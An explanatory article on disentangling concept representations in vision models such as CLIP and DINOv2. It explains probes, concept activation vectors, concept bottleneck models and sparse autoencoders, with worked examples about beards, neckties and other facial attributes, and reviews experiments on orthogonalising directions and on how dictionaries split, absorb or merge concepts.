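# Disentangling concept representations in vision models with labels and sparse dictionaries

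## How vision models hold concepts, and two ways to find them

A vision model is a neural network that computes something from an image, such as a class name, a depth map, or a match with a caption. The image passes through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into long lists of numbers called *activations*. Simple classifiers given only the activations can often detect whether a face has a beard or a bird has a striped belly, so the activations usually contain this information. But there may be no single number that represents the beard. Researchers study how activations represent *concepts*, meaning properties that a person can name and check in an image. They also try to disentangle these concepts, so that someone can read or change "beard" without also reading or changing "moustache" or "old".

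One family of methods starts from examples that people have labelled. Another, sparse dictionary learning, looks for recurring patterns in the activations, which are named afterwards. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 combines the two. Both families rely on roughly the same view of what makes up an activation.

### Activations of patches and of whole images

Most of the models in this literature are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into equal small squares called *patches* and turns each patch into a vector by a linear map. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, where self-attention mixes information between patches and a small feedforward network transforms each vector on its own. In the version of DINOv2 that *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes, every image becomes 261 vectors of 768 numbers each. 256 of them belong to the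 patches of a 16-by-16 grid, and another, the CLS token, gathers information about the whole image. The last four are registers, which belong to no patch. Fel and colleagues found that they capture things like illumination and motion blur.

An activation can therefore describe a patch or a whole image. To represent the whole image, researchers take the CLS token or average the patch vectors. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses one or the other depending on the model. Averaging weakens the signal from small features. If a beard fills 10 of the 256 patches, averaging shrinks its contribution to about 4% of what it is in those patches and loses its location.

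A patch's activation keeps its place in the grid, but it can contain information from other patches because self-attention copies information between them in layer after layer. Fel and colleagues even found patterns in DINOv2 that appear everywhere in an image except on the object they concern, and classification relies on these patterns.

Two models, CLIP and DINOv2, come up often. OpenAI trained CLIP (2021) on images paired with captions, so that an image's activation is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Meta trained DINOv2 (2023) on images without captions or labels, so that it produces matching activations for different views of the same image.

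### Concepts as directions

Nearly all the methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. If "beard" is a direction, then putting a beard on a face moves the point some way along that direction, whatever else is in the picture. This is the *linear representation hypothesis*, and Fel and colleagues give it an exact form. An activation a satisfies it if

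a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

where the d's are fixed directions of length one and the z's are strengths that vary from input to input. Each direction is an *atom*, and the atoms together make up a *dictionary*. There must be many more atoms than dimensions. Any two atoms must stand nearly at right angles, so that their dot product stays below some small ε. And for any one activation only a few of the strengths, at most k, may differ from zero.

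A space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. When there are more atoms than dimensions, some of their directions therefore have to overlap, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Researchers call this way of representing concepts *superposition*. Earlier work had proposed the idea, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks but left open how much of the result applies to real ones.

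The smallest case, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses as an illustration, represents three colours in only two dimensions. One solution is to make red, green and blue unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. For an input that is pure red with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. A rule that sets negative readings to zero then recovers the input exactly. If red and green appear together, each with strength 1, their vectors add up to a vector of length 1 pointing directly away from blue, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The rule still picks out the right colours, but at half their strength. If all three colours appear with equal strength, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

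So superposition works as long as few concepts are present at once, which is why the hypothesis includes the condition on sparsity. It works much better in high dimensions than in the plane, because the number of available directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions if a little overlap is allowed. Recovering all the features is harder than storing them, though. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a single linear map that recovers every combination of nonzero features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of those features.

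If this is how models store concepts, a single *neuron* (one entry of an activation) is a poor place to look for a concept, because each atom spreads over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many atoms. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) repeats the stock example of a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*.

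Some direct evidence suggests that activations in vision models add up in the required way. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a test with photographs of a dog, of a cat and of the two together. The sum of the two separate activations resembled the joint activation more than a calibrated baseline would predict. The effect was significant over ten further examples (p below 10⁻⁵) and absent in the raw pixels (p about 0.88), but ten examples is a small sample. A dog and a cat are also separate objects in separate places, so the activations for a beard and the face under it may not add up as neatly.

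The hypothesis only partly fits DINOv2. Fel and colleagues started from it but ended up proposing an alternative. The atoms they learned were less perpendicular to one another than the hypothesis predicts, and the activations were partly dense instead of strictly sparse. They suggest that each patch's activation is a sum of several mixtures, each of which places the patch among a few landmarks. One mixture might place it as a rabbit among animals, another as brown among colours, and a third as fluffy among textures. A concept would then be a bounded region around a landmark. If that is right, an activation pushed too far along "fluffy" may stop being meaningful, though a direction would still be a fair approximation for small moves.

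Superposition is also disputed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation for messy neurons in both image and language models. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a language-model neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's main vision result concerns InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

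If the same holds for vision transformers, part of the case for dictionaries falls away, but I would not expect all of it to.

People who decompose activations in CLIP and DINOv2 usually take them from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Because these activations sum many contributions, they mix concepts even if each contribution represents only one.

### Finding a concept from labels

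The simplest tool is the *linear probe*, a linear classifier that takes activations as its input. To probe for beards, one collects activations a from images of faces with and without beards, then fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that σ(w·a + b) is near 1 for bearded faces and near 0 for the rest. The sigmoid σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on new images, this shows that the activations encode the information linearly, but not that the model uses it.

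In 2018 Kim and colleagues turned this idea into a way of explaining classifiers. Their *concept activation vector* (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the boundary that a linear classifier draws between the activations of concept examples and those of other images. Their test, TCAV, can then measure, for example, the share of zebra images whose zebra score would rise if their activations moved a tiny step along the CAV for "striped". Stevens, Chao and colleagues object in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025) that TCAV reveals correlations and cannot establish that a concept drives the decision. This is slightly too strong, since a derivative does describe how the score responds to a change, though only a tiny one. The CAV itself is a greater weakness, because it is whatever direction best separates the two sets of images. If most of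 the bearded faces used to find a CAV for "beard" also have short hair, the CAV will point partly towards short hair.

The piles usually come from public datasets, and later experiments draw on three of them:

- CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as eyeglasses or a goatee.
- CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with annotations for 312 attributes, among them the pattern of the belly.
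- COCO has photographs of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined the objects of 80 categories.

Probes and CAVs inspect a finished model. A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM), which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts the concepts on the path to the answer. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write most of its variants in one form:

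ĉ = σ(W_c a + b_c)

ŷ = softmax(W_y ĉ + b_y)

Each row of W_c is the direction of one named concept, so the first line acts as a bank of probes that scores every concept between 0 and 1. The second line predicts the class using only those scores. The training loss is the class error plus λ times the concept error, so λ sets how much the concept labels count. Joint training fits both lines together, while sequential training fits the concepts before the classifier. This design is appealing because a person can correct the concept scores. If the model misses a striped belly, for example, they can overwrite that score and see whether the predicted species changes.

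The original concept bottleneck model (CBM) has to be trained with the bottleneck in place, and Stevens and colleagues add that it can be edited only in the last concept layer, which retains no information about position. Later variants relax the training requirement. For instance, the post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues attaches a bottleneck to an existing model and takes the concept directions from a ready-made bank.

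Using one number per concept also limits the information that reaches the classifier, so accuracy suffers if the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with the *concept embedding model*, which gives every concept a vector. For each concept, the model uses the image to compute a vector v⁺ for "present", a vector v⁻ for "absent" and a probability p that the concept is there. It then passes p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻ to the classifier. The concept labels supervise only p. The vectors can also carry other information that helps with the final task, so the vector for "beard" may well encode the shape of the jaw. This improves accuracy but makes the concept label a less reliable description of what the vector represents.

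### Finding concepts without labels

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to recover the dictionary from the activations alone. It is a small network, separate from the vision model, which stays as it is. Stevens and colleagues use the basic version. Its encoder turns an activation a into a code z:

z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

Its decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

â = W_dec z + b_dec

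The encoder subtracts the offset vector b_dec and the decoder adds it back, so the code only has to describe how an activation differs from a typical one. Each row of W_enc detects one pattern, and b_enc sets how strong the pattern must be to produce a positive value. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The entries of z are the *latents*, and there are many more of them than entries in a. One of the SAEs that Stevens and colleagues trained has 24,576. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, called its atom.

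Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

over a large number of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges for every unit of strength and so pushes most latents to zero. SAE training usually holds the atoms at length one, since otherwise the network could dodge the charge with tiny strengths and very long atoms.

A toy case with three dimensions shows the parts at work. Let the atom for "beard" be (1, 0, 0), the atom for "hat" (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the atom for "earring" (0, 0, 1), with b_dec at zero. The activation to rebuild is (2.2, 1.6, 0.1). One unit of beard and two units of hat give

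1·(1, 0, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.2, 1.6, 0)

which leaves only the 0.1 in the last place unexplained, a squared error of 0.01.

Taking the dot product of the activation with each atom gives the wrong strengths. For the beard atom it gives 2.2 instead of 1, because the hat atom points partly the same way. The encoder row for "beard" must be something like (1, −0.75, 0), which gives 2.2 − 1.2 = 1 and is unaffected by the strength of the hat atom. So the direction used to read a concept can differ from the one used to write it, even when both are correct.

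To remove the beard, one sets the atom's strength to zero, decodes, and adds back the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Stevens and colleagues include this last step so that the edit does not also erase what the dictionary misses. Here the result is (1.2, 1.6, 0.1).

With λ at 0.2 the loss in this example is 0.01 + 0.2·3 = 0.61. Lowering the hat from 2 to 1.9 raises the squared error to 0.02 but cuts the charge to 0.58, for a total of 0.60. The penalty therefore rewards the SAE for understating concepts that are plainly there. Newer designs enforce sparsity by other means, partly to avoid this shrinkage:

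- TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input. The budget is rigid: with k = 1 the toy activation would keep its hat and lose its beard.
- BatchTopK applies the budget to a whole batch, so that a busy patch can use more latents than a blank stretch of sky as long as the average stays at k.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold of its own, which it learns in training. Values above the threshold pass unchanged, and values below it become zero.

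Matryoshka SAEs instead change the dictionary, nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and can be combined with the designs above. During training, the SAE reconstructs the activation from, say, the first thousand latents alone, then from the first four thousand, and so on, and the loss sums the errors. Early latents tend to represent broader concepts than later ones.

Fel and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on DINOv2 activations, with 32,000 atoms and an average of 8 active latents per patch vector. They trained it on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.4 million photographs, and it accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations. People name a latent after training by looking at the images that activate it most strongly and deciding what they have in common.

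Simple algebra also connects probes trained on labels to dictionary atoms. If a is close to the sum of the z_k d_k, then a probe's output w·a is close to the sum of the z_k (w·d_k). The probe is therefore approximately a weighted sum of latents, where each latent's weight is the dot product of its atom with w. Fel and colleagues use this to find which atoms a classifier or a depth estimator relies on.

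### Where each route falls short

Labels can only reveal concepts that someone chose to label. CelebA's 40 attributes cannot reveal that a model responds to studio lighting, because studio lighting isn't one of them. SAEs can find concepts that annotators would be unlikely to list. In CLIP, Stevens and colleagues found a latent for accidents, which responds to car crashes, plane crashes, cartoon crashes and damaged metal in general.

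An SAE may never learn the concept that a user wants, because its loss does not refer to specific concepts such as beards or bellies. It learns a latent for a concept only if the latent reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty, and a rare or faint concept may not meet that condition. In the toy example, the leftover 0.1 could be a faint trace of an earring. Switching on the earring latent at strength s would make that part of the loss (0.1 − s)² + 0.2s, which equals 0.01 + s². Any strength above zero increases the loss, so the SAE leaves the earring out of the code.

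Stevens and colleagues found such a gap when they compared CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP's SAE had a latent for Brazil that responded to images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest match they found for DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian images, but images of lamps activated it most strongly. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on language. That is plausible, but the missing latent doesn't prove it, since DINOv2 might represent the concept in a form that this SAE did not pick up. Rocchi and colleagues warn that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or initialisation can yield a very different dictionary with a similar reconstruction error.

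A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the latents mean anything to a person. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a dictionary can satisfy all the formal conditions of the linear representation hypothesis, with many atoms that overlap little and only a few active at a time, and still divide the activations in ways that match no human concept.

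## What it means for two concepts to be entangled

Beards and neckties often appear together in CelebA because both are common in photographs of men and rare in photographs of women. People who call the two concepts entangled may mean that their labels are correlated, so a photograph that shows a beard is more likely to show a necktie. They may mean that the directions fitted for the two concepts are similar, with a cosine well above zero. Or they may mean that changing one concept also changes the other, so an edit meant to add a necktie also adds some beard. Correlation is a property of the photographs, similarity is a property of the fitted directions, and the side effects of an edit depend on what the model does when its activations change.

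Correlated labels can produce similar directions even in a model that keeps the two concepts apart. Take 1,000 imaginary faces, of which 200 have beards, 200 have neckties and 80 have both. Suppose the model adds a vector b to the activation for a beard and a vector n for a necktie, where b and n have length one and are perpendicular. The simplest CAV for "beard" is the mean activation of the bearded faces minus the mean activation of the rest. Neckties appear on 40% of the bearded faces (80 of 200) but only 15% of the others (120 of 800), so this CAV is

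b + 0.25n

By the same calculation, the CAV for "necktie" is n + 0.25b. The cosine between the two CAVs is about 0.47, although the cosine between b and n is zero and the labels have a correlation of only 0.25. Adding the necktie CAV to an activation therefore also adds a quarter of the beard vector b.

The problem here is in the CAVs, and better data would fix it. If neckties were equally common on faces with and without beards, the two CAVs would be exactly b and n. In another model, b and n might overlap, and then the CAVs would overlap even with balanced data. A cosine of 0.47 between two CAVs could arise in either case.

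### Pushing the directions apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to separate the directions without retraining the vision model. They start with CAVs fitted one at a time. Each image has a label of +1 or −1 for the concept, and the fit predicts the activations from the labels, the reverse of what a linear probe does. With the activations as the rows of a matrix Z and the labels in a vector t, it chooses a direction w and an offset μ to minimise

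‖Z − twᵀ − μ‖²

They call the result a Pattern-CAV and use it because an ordinary classifier's weights also pick up noise and unrelated features. For labels of ±1, w is half the difference between the two mean activations, so the contamination in the example above affects w directly, and the fit for "necktie" does not take "beard" into account.

To see how entangled the CAVs are, they scale each to length one, stack them as the rows of a matrix C and compute CCᵀ, which contains the cosine of every pair. On CelebA this matrix has two large blocks, one for attributes associated with men, such as moustaches and neckties, and one for attributes associated with women, such as lipstick and heavy makeup. "Moustache" and "heavy makeup" point in roughly opposite directions. CelebA labels "No Beard" instead of "beard", so the direction for "beard" is the reverse of that CAV.

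They then summarise each concept's row of the matrix in an orthogonality score. For N concepts,

O_i = 1 − (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(c_i, c_j)|

A score of 1 means the CAV is perpendicular to all the others, and 0 means it lies along the same line as all of them. The absolute value makes opposite directions count as entangled too.

Suppose the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" have a cosine of 0.8, and "eyeglasses" has a cosine of 0.1 with each. "Beard" scores 1 − (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, "necktie" also scores 0.55, and "eyeglasses" scores 0.9. With more concepts, averaging can hide a highly entangled pair. If the "beard" CAV had a cosine of 0.8 with "necktie" and zero with CelebA's other 38 attributes, "beard" would score 0.98.

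The training penalty is less forgiving:

L_orth = ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

This is the sum of the squared entries of the cosine matrix after subtracting the identity matrix I, which removes each CAV's cosine with itself. Squaring gives disproportionate weight to pairs whose cosines are far from zero. For the three CAVs above, the sum is 2(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.32, of which "beard" and "necktie" contribute 1.28.

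The full loss is L_CAV + α·L_orth, where L_CAV is the original fitting error. Setting α to zero leaves the CAVs unchanged. A very large α makes them perpendicular, but they may no longer represent their concepts, since random perpendicular directions also satisfy the penalty. A weighted version multiplies the entries for chosen pairs by a factor β before squaring them, so β = 100 makes a pair's penalty 10,000 times as large, and a β below 1 reduces it.

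Erogullari and colleagues measure AUROC to check that a direction still detects its concept. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher along the direction than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest stopping training if AUROC falls too far.

This approach should work well in the example with 1,000 faces, because the perpendicular pair closest to b + 0.25n and n + 0.25b is exactly b and n. That result depends on the model having stored the concepts at right angles, and on each concept being mixed into the other's direction by the same amount.

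### What the experiments found

Erogullari and colleagues ran their main experiments on VGG16 and ResNet18, two convolutional networks they trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA. They took CAVs for the 40 attributes from the last convolutional layer and fine-tuned them for 300 epochs with α = 0.01. The CAVs became perpendicular or nearly so. In most runs the average AUROC rose at first, then declined and settled slightly lower. The researchers attribute the early rise to fitting all the directions together.

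They also varied α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on VGG16, starting from random directions. Values between 10⁻⁴ and 1 gave perfect orthogonality and a slightly higher average AUROC than no penalty, while much larger values made AUROC drop sharply. But the effect varied by concept. In the fine-tuning run on VGG16, "pale skin" gained the most AUROC, "young" lost the most and "black hair" barely changed. Youth may be hard to separate from attributes like grey hair and a receding hairline without losing part of what "young" means.

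FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset of 50 bird classes assembled from interchangeable parts, allowed a more controlled test. The team gave each type of beak a matching tail in 70% of cases and split the other 30% equally between the two remaining tails, so any link between a beak and a tail came from how they assembled the data. The CAVs again became nearly perpendicular and largely kept their AUROC.

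To see whether the side effects disappear, the team used a diffusion autoencoder, a generative model that compresses a face into a vector and redraws the face from it. Adding the ordinary necktie CAV to the vector put a necktie on the person but sometimes also added a moustache and eyeglasses. The orthogonalised CAV added the necktie with much less of the moustache and eyeglasses. This is the most direct evidence on neckties, but it consists of example faces judged by eye, with no count of how often each CAV caused a side effect.

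A second test measured the damage from removing a concept. The team added a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others, so that a new VGG16 would learn the timestamp as a shortcut. They also drew a white box on half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without, which entangled the box with the timestamp. They then suppressed the timestamp with P-ClArC, a method that subtracts the part of an activation that lies along a CAV.

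The uncorrected network did poorly when every test image had the timestamp. Subtracting the ordinary CAV helped slightly on these images but cut accuracy substantially on clean ones, which suggests it also removed useful information. Subtracting the orthogonalised CAV, fitted with α = 1 and β = 100, gave good accuracy on both sets. Heatmaps for the orthogonalised CAV concentrated more on the timestamp, while those for the ordinary CAV partly highlighted the box.

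This is good evidence that orthogonalising can reduce side effects when two concepts are plainly separate and are linked by a known accident of the data. Beards and neckties are a similar case, but other pairs fit this description less well.

### What right angles leave open

The strengths along two perpendicular directions can be statistically dependent. Suppose the method recovers b and n exactly in the example with 1,000 faces. The strength along b is then 1 for faces with a beard and 0 for the others, and the strength along n is 1 for faces with a necktie and 0 for the others. These strengths equal the labels, so their correlation is also 0.25. In general, the covariance between the strengths along two directions u and v is uᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and this can be nonzero even when uᵀv = 0.

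Teneggi and Sulam (2024) prove a related result for models with a linear output in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*. In three or more dimensions, the output can depend statistically on a concept even when their directions are perpendicular, and it can be independent of the concept when they are not. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives a visual example in which a patch counts as either a car or a tree, so a high strength for one goes with a low strength for the other.

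Accurate detectors of beards and neckties must have correlated outputs on CelebA, so correlated strengths are not a fault in themselves. They become a problem when someone takes a high score for a concept to mean that the model relies on it.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show that correlated concepts can mislead a linear probe. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artifact, so it could not have learned to use the artifact. They then audited the classifier on images where they had inserted the artifact mostly into melanomas. As the correlation between melanoma and the artifact rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe assigned the artifact up to 12% of the total importance. Their own method, which divides a layer's variance among all the concepts and the outcome together, assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers.

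Pahde and Samek, who helped develop the orthogonality penalty, also co-wrote this paper, which describes forced orthogonality as a fix for one symptom of analysing concepts singly. The paper argues this but doesn't test it, since its seven baselines don't include orthogonalised CAVs. ICON also has its own bias. It assigns variance that concepts share to the strongest contributor, so it may undercount a second concept that the model also uses.

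Concepts can also overlap in meaning. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) argues that the directions for "car" and "red" should be perpendicular if the concepts are independent, because otherwise some patches would count as red merely for showing a car. The argument fails for "car" and "car door", since a patch showing a car door may rightly count as both. Beards and moustaches are closer to "car" and "car door" because both are facial hair and they often grow together, so their representations may reasonably share a component.

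Making such concepts perpendicular can create a new side effect. Suppose a model stores "beard" and "moustache" as atoms with a cosine of 0.6. The nearest perpendicular pair turns each direction by about 18 degrees. Each new direction still has a cosine of 0.95 with its original, so AUROC might hardly change. But the new moustache direction equals 1.19 times the moustache atom minus 0.40 times the beard atom, so adding a moustache would now remove some of the beard. A β below 1 for this pair would reduce the problem, but someone has to decide which pairs should get one.

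Concept directions must also overlap when they outnumber the dimensions. CelebA's 40 attributes can all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, but the 32,000 atoms that Fel and colleagues learned for DINOv2 cannot. This forced overlap is small on average. For N unit vectors in m dimensions, L_orth cannot fall below N²/m − N, which for that dictionary corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.036. A shortage of dimensions therefore doesn't explain a cosine of 0.8 between "beard" and "necktie".

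Finally, two concepts can have separate directions and still be entangled in their effects. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained SAEs on two language models using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most latents predicted only one concept, but turning up the best latent for a concept often changed the other concepts too. The team measured selectivity as the effect on the target concept divided by the summed effects on the values of all the other concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84 for the SAEs they tabulated.

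Turning up two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the latents barely interacted, yet there were still side effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest that optimising for orthogonality may fail to recover independent mechanisms. Four concepts in generated sentences are a narrow basis for judging vision models, but this kind of count would make the necktie test much stronger.

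### Three dictionaries for editing images

A picture can reveal side effects that a cosine misses. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, generate counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an image that show what a change to one concept would look like. Their system, DiDAE, computes an image's activation with a frozen model and moves it along one dictionary direction, up to the highest or lowest strength found in validation images. A diffusion model then redraws the image from the changed activation. The system accepts any dictionary, and they built three kinds:

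- Procrustes alignment uses labels. With centred activations in Z and labels in S, they decompose ZᵀS into UΣVᵀ and take the columns of UVᵀ as directions. The columns of ZᵀS are Pattern-CAVs up to scale, and UVᵀ is the nearest perpendicular set, so this imposes outright the right angles that Erogullari and colleagues encourage with a penalty.
- Singular value decomposition (SVD) uses no labels. It returns perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them.
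- A sparse autoencoder also uses no labels, and its atoms need not be perpendicular.

Bender and colleagues compared Procrustes and SVD on Square, a synthetic dataset. The classifier has to judge the brightness of a small square, but in 98% of the training images it can infer the answer from the background. They retrained the classifier with counterfactuals and measured Gain, the percentage by which retraining reduced its shortfall from perfect accuracy, with accuracy averaged over groups of images. Gain was 79.2% for Procrustes and 78.2% for SVD. Across four random seeds, the Procrustes result had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the one-point difference is weak evidence that Procrustes is better.

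The SVD directions separated the concepts less cleanly than their Gain suggests. One controlled the square's brightness and another the background's, but the other two leading directions mixed horizontal and vertical position. Variance can identify the plane in which position varies without identifying the axes within it, and labels remove that ambiguity. The mixing probably reduced Gain only slightly because position was irrelevant to the task.

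One test of the sparse autoencoder used images that each contained about four three-digit numbers. The numbers came from a set of 1,000, and the activations had 512 dimensions. Setting one latent to zero erased its number and left the neighbouring numbers intact. But examples were kept only if re-encoding the new image confirmed that the chosen latent, and no other, had switched off. The examples therefore show that clean edits are possible, but not how common they are.

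No dataset had all three kinds of dictionary, so the results do not establish which kind disentangles best. On CelebA, most edits using the Procrustes directions for "blond hair" and "male" changed one attribute without the other. The paper acknowledges that the scoring model favours its method, because that model was trained on the same annotations as the dictionary.

Another result is relevant to the timestamp test. When they removed the shortcut's direction from the activations and retrained a linear probe, Gain was only 22.6 on CelebA and 53.4 on Square, compared with 70.6 and 84.7 for retraining on counterfactuals. They suggest that a large pretrained model spreads a concept over several redundant directions, so removing one leaves the rest. If so, even a perfectly isolated CAV may not be enough to remove a concept.

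### How dictionaries split, absorb and merge concepts

An SAE is trained without labels, but correlations between concepts still affect its atoms because they change which code has the lowest training loss. Most research on the resulting failures concerns language models, though the same arithmetic applies to images.

In *feature splitting*, several narrow latents replace one general latent. A small SAE might have one latent for beards, while a larger one has latents for dark beards, grey beards and beards in profile, but none for beards in general. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models the simplest case, in which the narrow latents all keep the general latent's atom and each is active on its own share of the inputs. Every image gets the same reconstruction as before, from one latent at the same strength, so neither the error nor the sparsity penalty changes. Splitting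 reduces the error only once the narrow latents' atoms can differ slightly, because an atom fitted to grey beards reconstructs them better.

Splitting a concept across several latents makes it look missing when each latent is checked alone. If three latents each cover a different third of the beards, each one misses two-thirds of them. Mueller and colleagues found that a probe's performance on a concept generally levelled off at about ten latents, which is one reason to match a concept to a group of latents.

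*Absorption* occurs when one concept implies another. A goatee is a kind of beard, so a face with a goatee should activate both latents. Let b and g be perpendicular vectors of length one for "beard" and "goatee". A plain beard gives the activation b, and a goatee gives b + g. Separate latents reconstruct the goatee with a strength of 1 each, which adds 2 to the L1 penalty. If the goatee atom instead points along b + g, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstructions have zero error, so the L1 penalty favors the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* presents this as a general result for perpendicular features where one appears only with the other.

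The beard latent then does not activate on goatees. Its encoder row can be b − g, which gives 1 for a plain beard and 0 for a goatee, so the latent detects beards other than goatees. Someone who named it by looking at the images that activate it most strongly would see only beards and call it "beard".

To detect absorption, researchers need an independent way to find the concept. The usual test, which *Tree SAE* (2026) follows, uses the first letters of words. Researchers fit a probe for a letter, select the latents that detect the letter best, and count the cases those latents miss. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, one broad set of language-model SAEs had mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35, and the rates rose with dictionary width and sparsity. Measuring how common absorption is for beards and goatees would require a test on images.

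The specific concepts can disappear instead. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word absorption for a family of concepts that collapses into one shared direction, and calculate when this is cheaper. Imagine a face with a moustache, a goatee and sideburns, each made up of a common "facial hair" vector plus a distinctive part of length α. (This α has nothing to do with the weight in the orthogonality loss.) With k such concepts present and a charge of λ for every active latent, separate latents cost λk. A single "facial hair" latent costs λ, plus an error of α²k for the distinctive parts it leaves out. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

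λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For three concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Above it, the cheaper code records facial hair without saying which kind.

*Composition* requires only that concepts often occur together, not that they have such a family relationship. If a face has both a beard and a necktie, a single "beard and necktie" latent can reconstruct it with a strength of 1.41, whereas separate latents would need a strength of 1 each, as in the goatee example. The correlation between the labels is then built into a single atom, so turning the latent up to add a necktie also adds a beard. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites evidence that such mixtures are common. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of a first and found that the atoms often broke down into simpler parts.

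Both *Tree SAE* and *C²R* (2026) estimate composition by averaging each atom's highest cosine with any other atom. A merged "beard and necktie" atom would raise this average if separate atoms for "beard" and "necktie" also existed. The split beard latents that share one atom would also raise it, because their cosine with each other is 1, even though none of them mixes two concepts. A low value is therefore better evidence that the dictionary has little redundancy than that its concepts are separate. *C²R* adds a training penalty meant to reduce splitting and absorption, and it had the lowest composition and absorption scores in tests on two 8-billion-parameter language models.

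None of these scores can show whether a latent for "beard and necktie" should be two latents, but labelled photographs of bearded men without neckties can, because the merged latent matches neither the "beard" label nor the "necktie" label on them. Some methods use such labels to separate concepts by training different groups of latents in stages.

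## Comparing labelled concepts with discovered ones

Labels can also be useful after an SAE has finished training, because researchers can use them to judge its dictionary. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well.
2. Small changes in the random seed, the dictionary size or the sparsity lead training to different ones.
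3. Reconstruction error therefore cannot show which dictionary matches the model's concepts, so researchers need an outside reference.

### Why reconstruction cannot pick a dictionary

Suppose the rows of a matrix A hold activations, the rows of Z hold their codes and the rows of D hold the atoms, so that A ≈ ZD. For any invertible matrix R of the right size,

ZD = (ZR⁻¹)(RD)

so the atoms in RD reconstruct every activation exactly as well as the atoms in D. Most choices of R would make the codes dense or negative, which an SAE does not allow, but some alternatives survive. In the goatee example, two different dictionaries had zero error, and the one that merged the goatee with the beard even had the lower sparsity penalty. Mathematicians call such a problem *non-identifiable*, because the data do not single out one answer.

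Sparsity can still remove much of the ambiguity. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested this on artificial activations of 768 numbers, each a sum of about 60 atoms from a known dictionary. When that dictionary had 3,072 atoms, a TopK SAE recovered them with an average cosine of 0.98. The average fell to 0.81 with 6,144 atoms and to 0.18 with 12,288. Their own method drops the encoder and solves for the best sparse code of each input separately. It recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried, so the data determined the dictionary even where the SAE failed to find it. Some of what looks like non-identifiability may therefore be a weakness of SAE training. It is unknown which setting is closest to DINOv2.

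In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured instability in vision models by training each SAE four times on the same ImageNet activations, changing only the random seed. To compare two runs, they paired the atoms of the two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity, which they call the *stability*. On DINOv2, a TopK SAE with 2,000 atoms explained 89.5% of the variance but had a stability of only 0.54. Two sets of random directions would score about 0.1.

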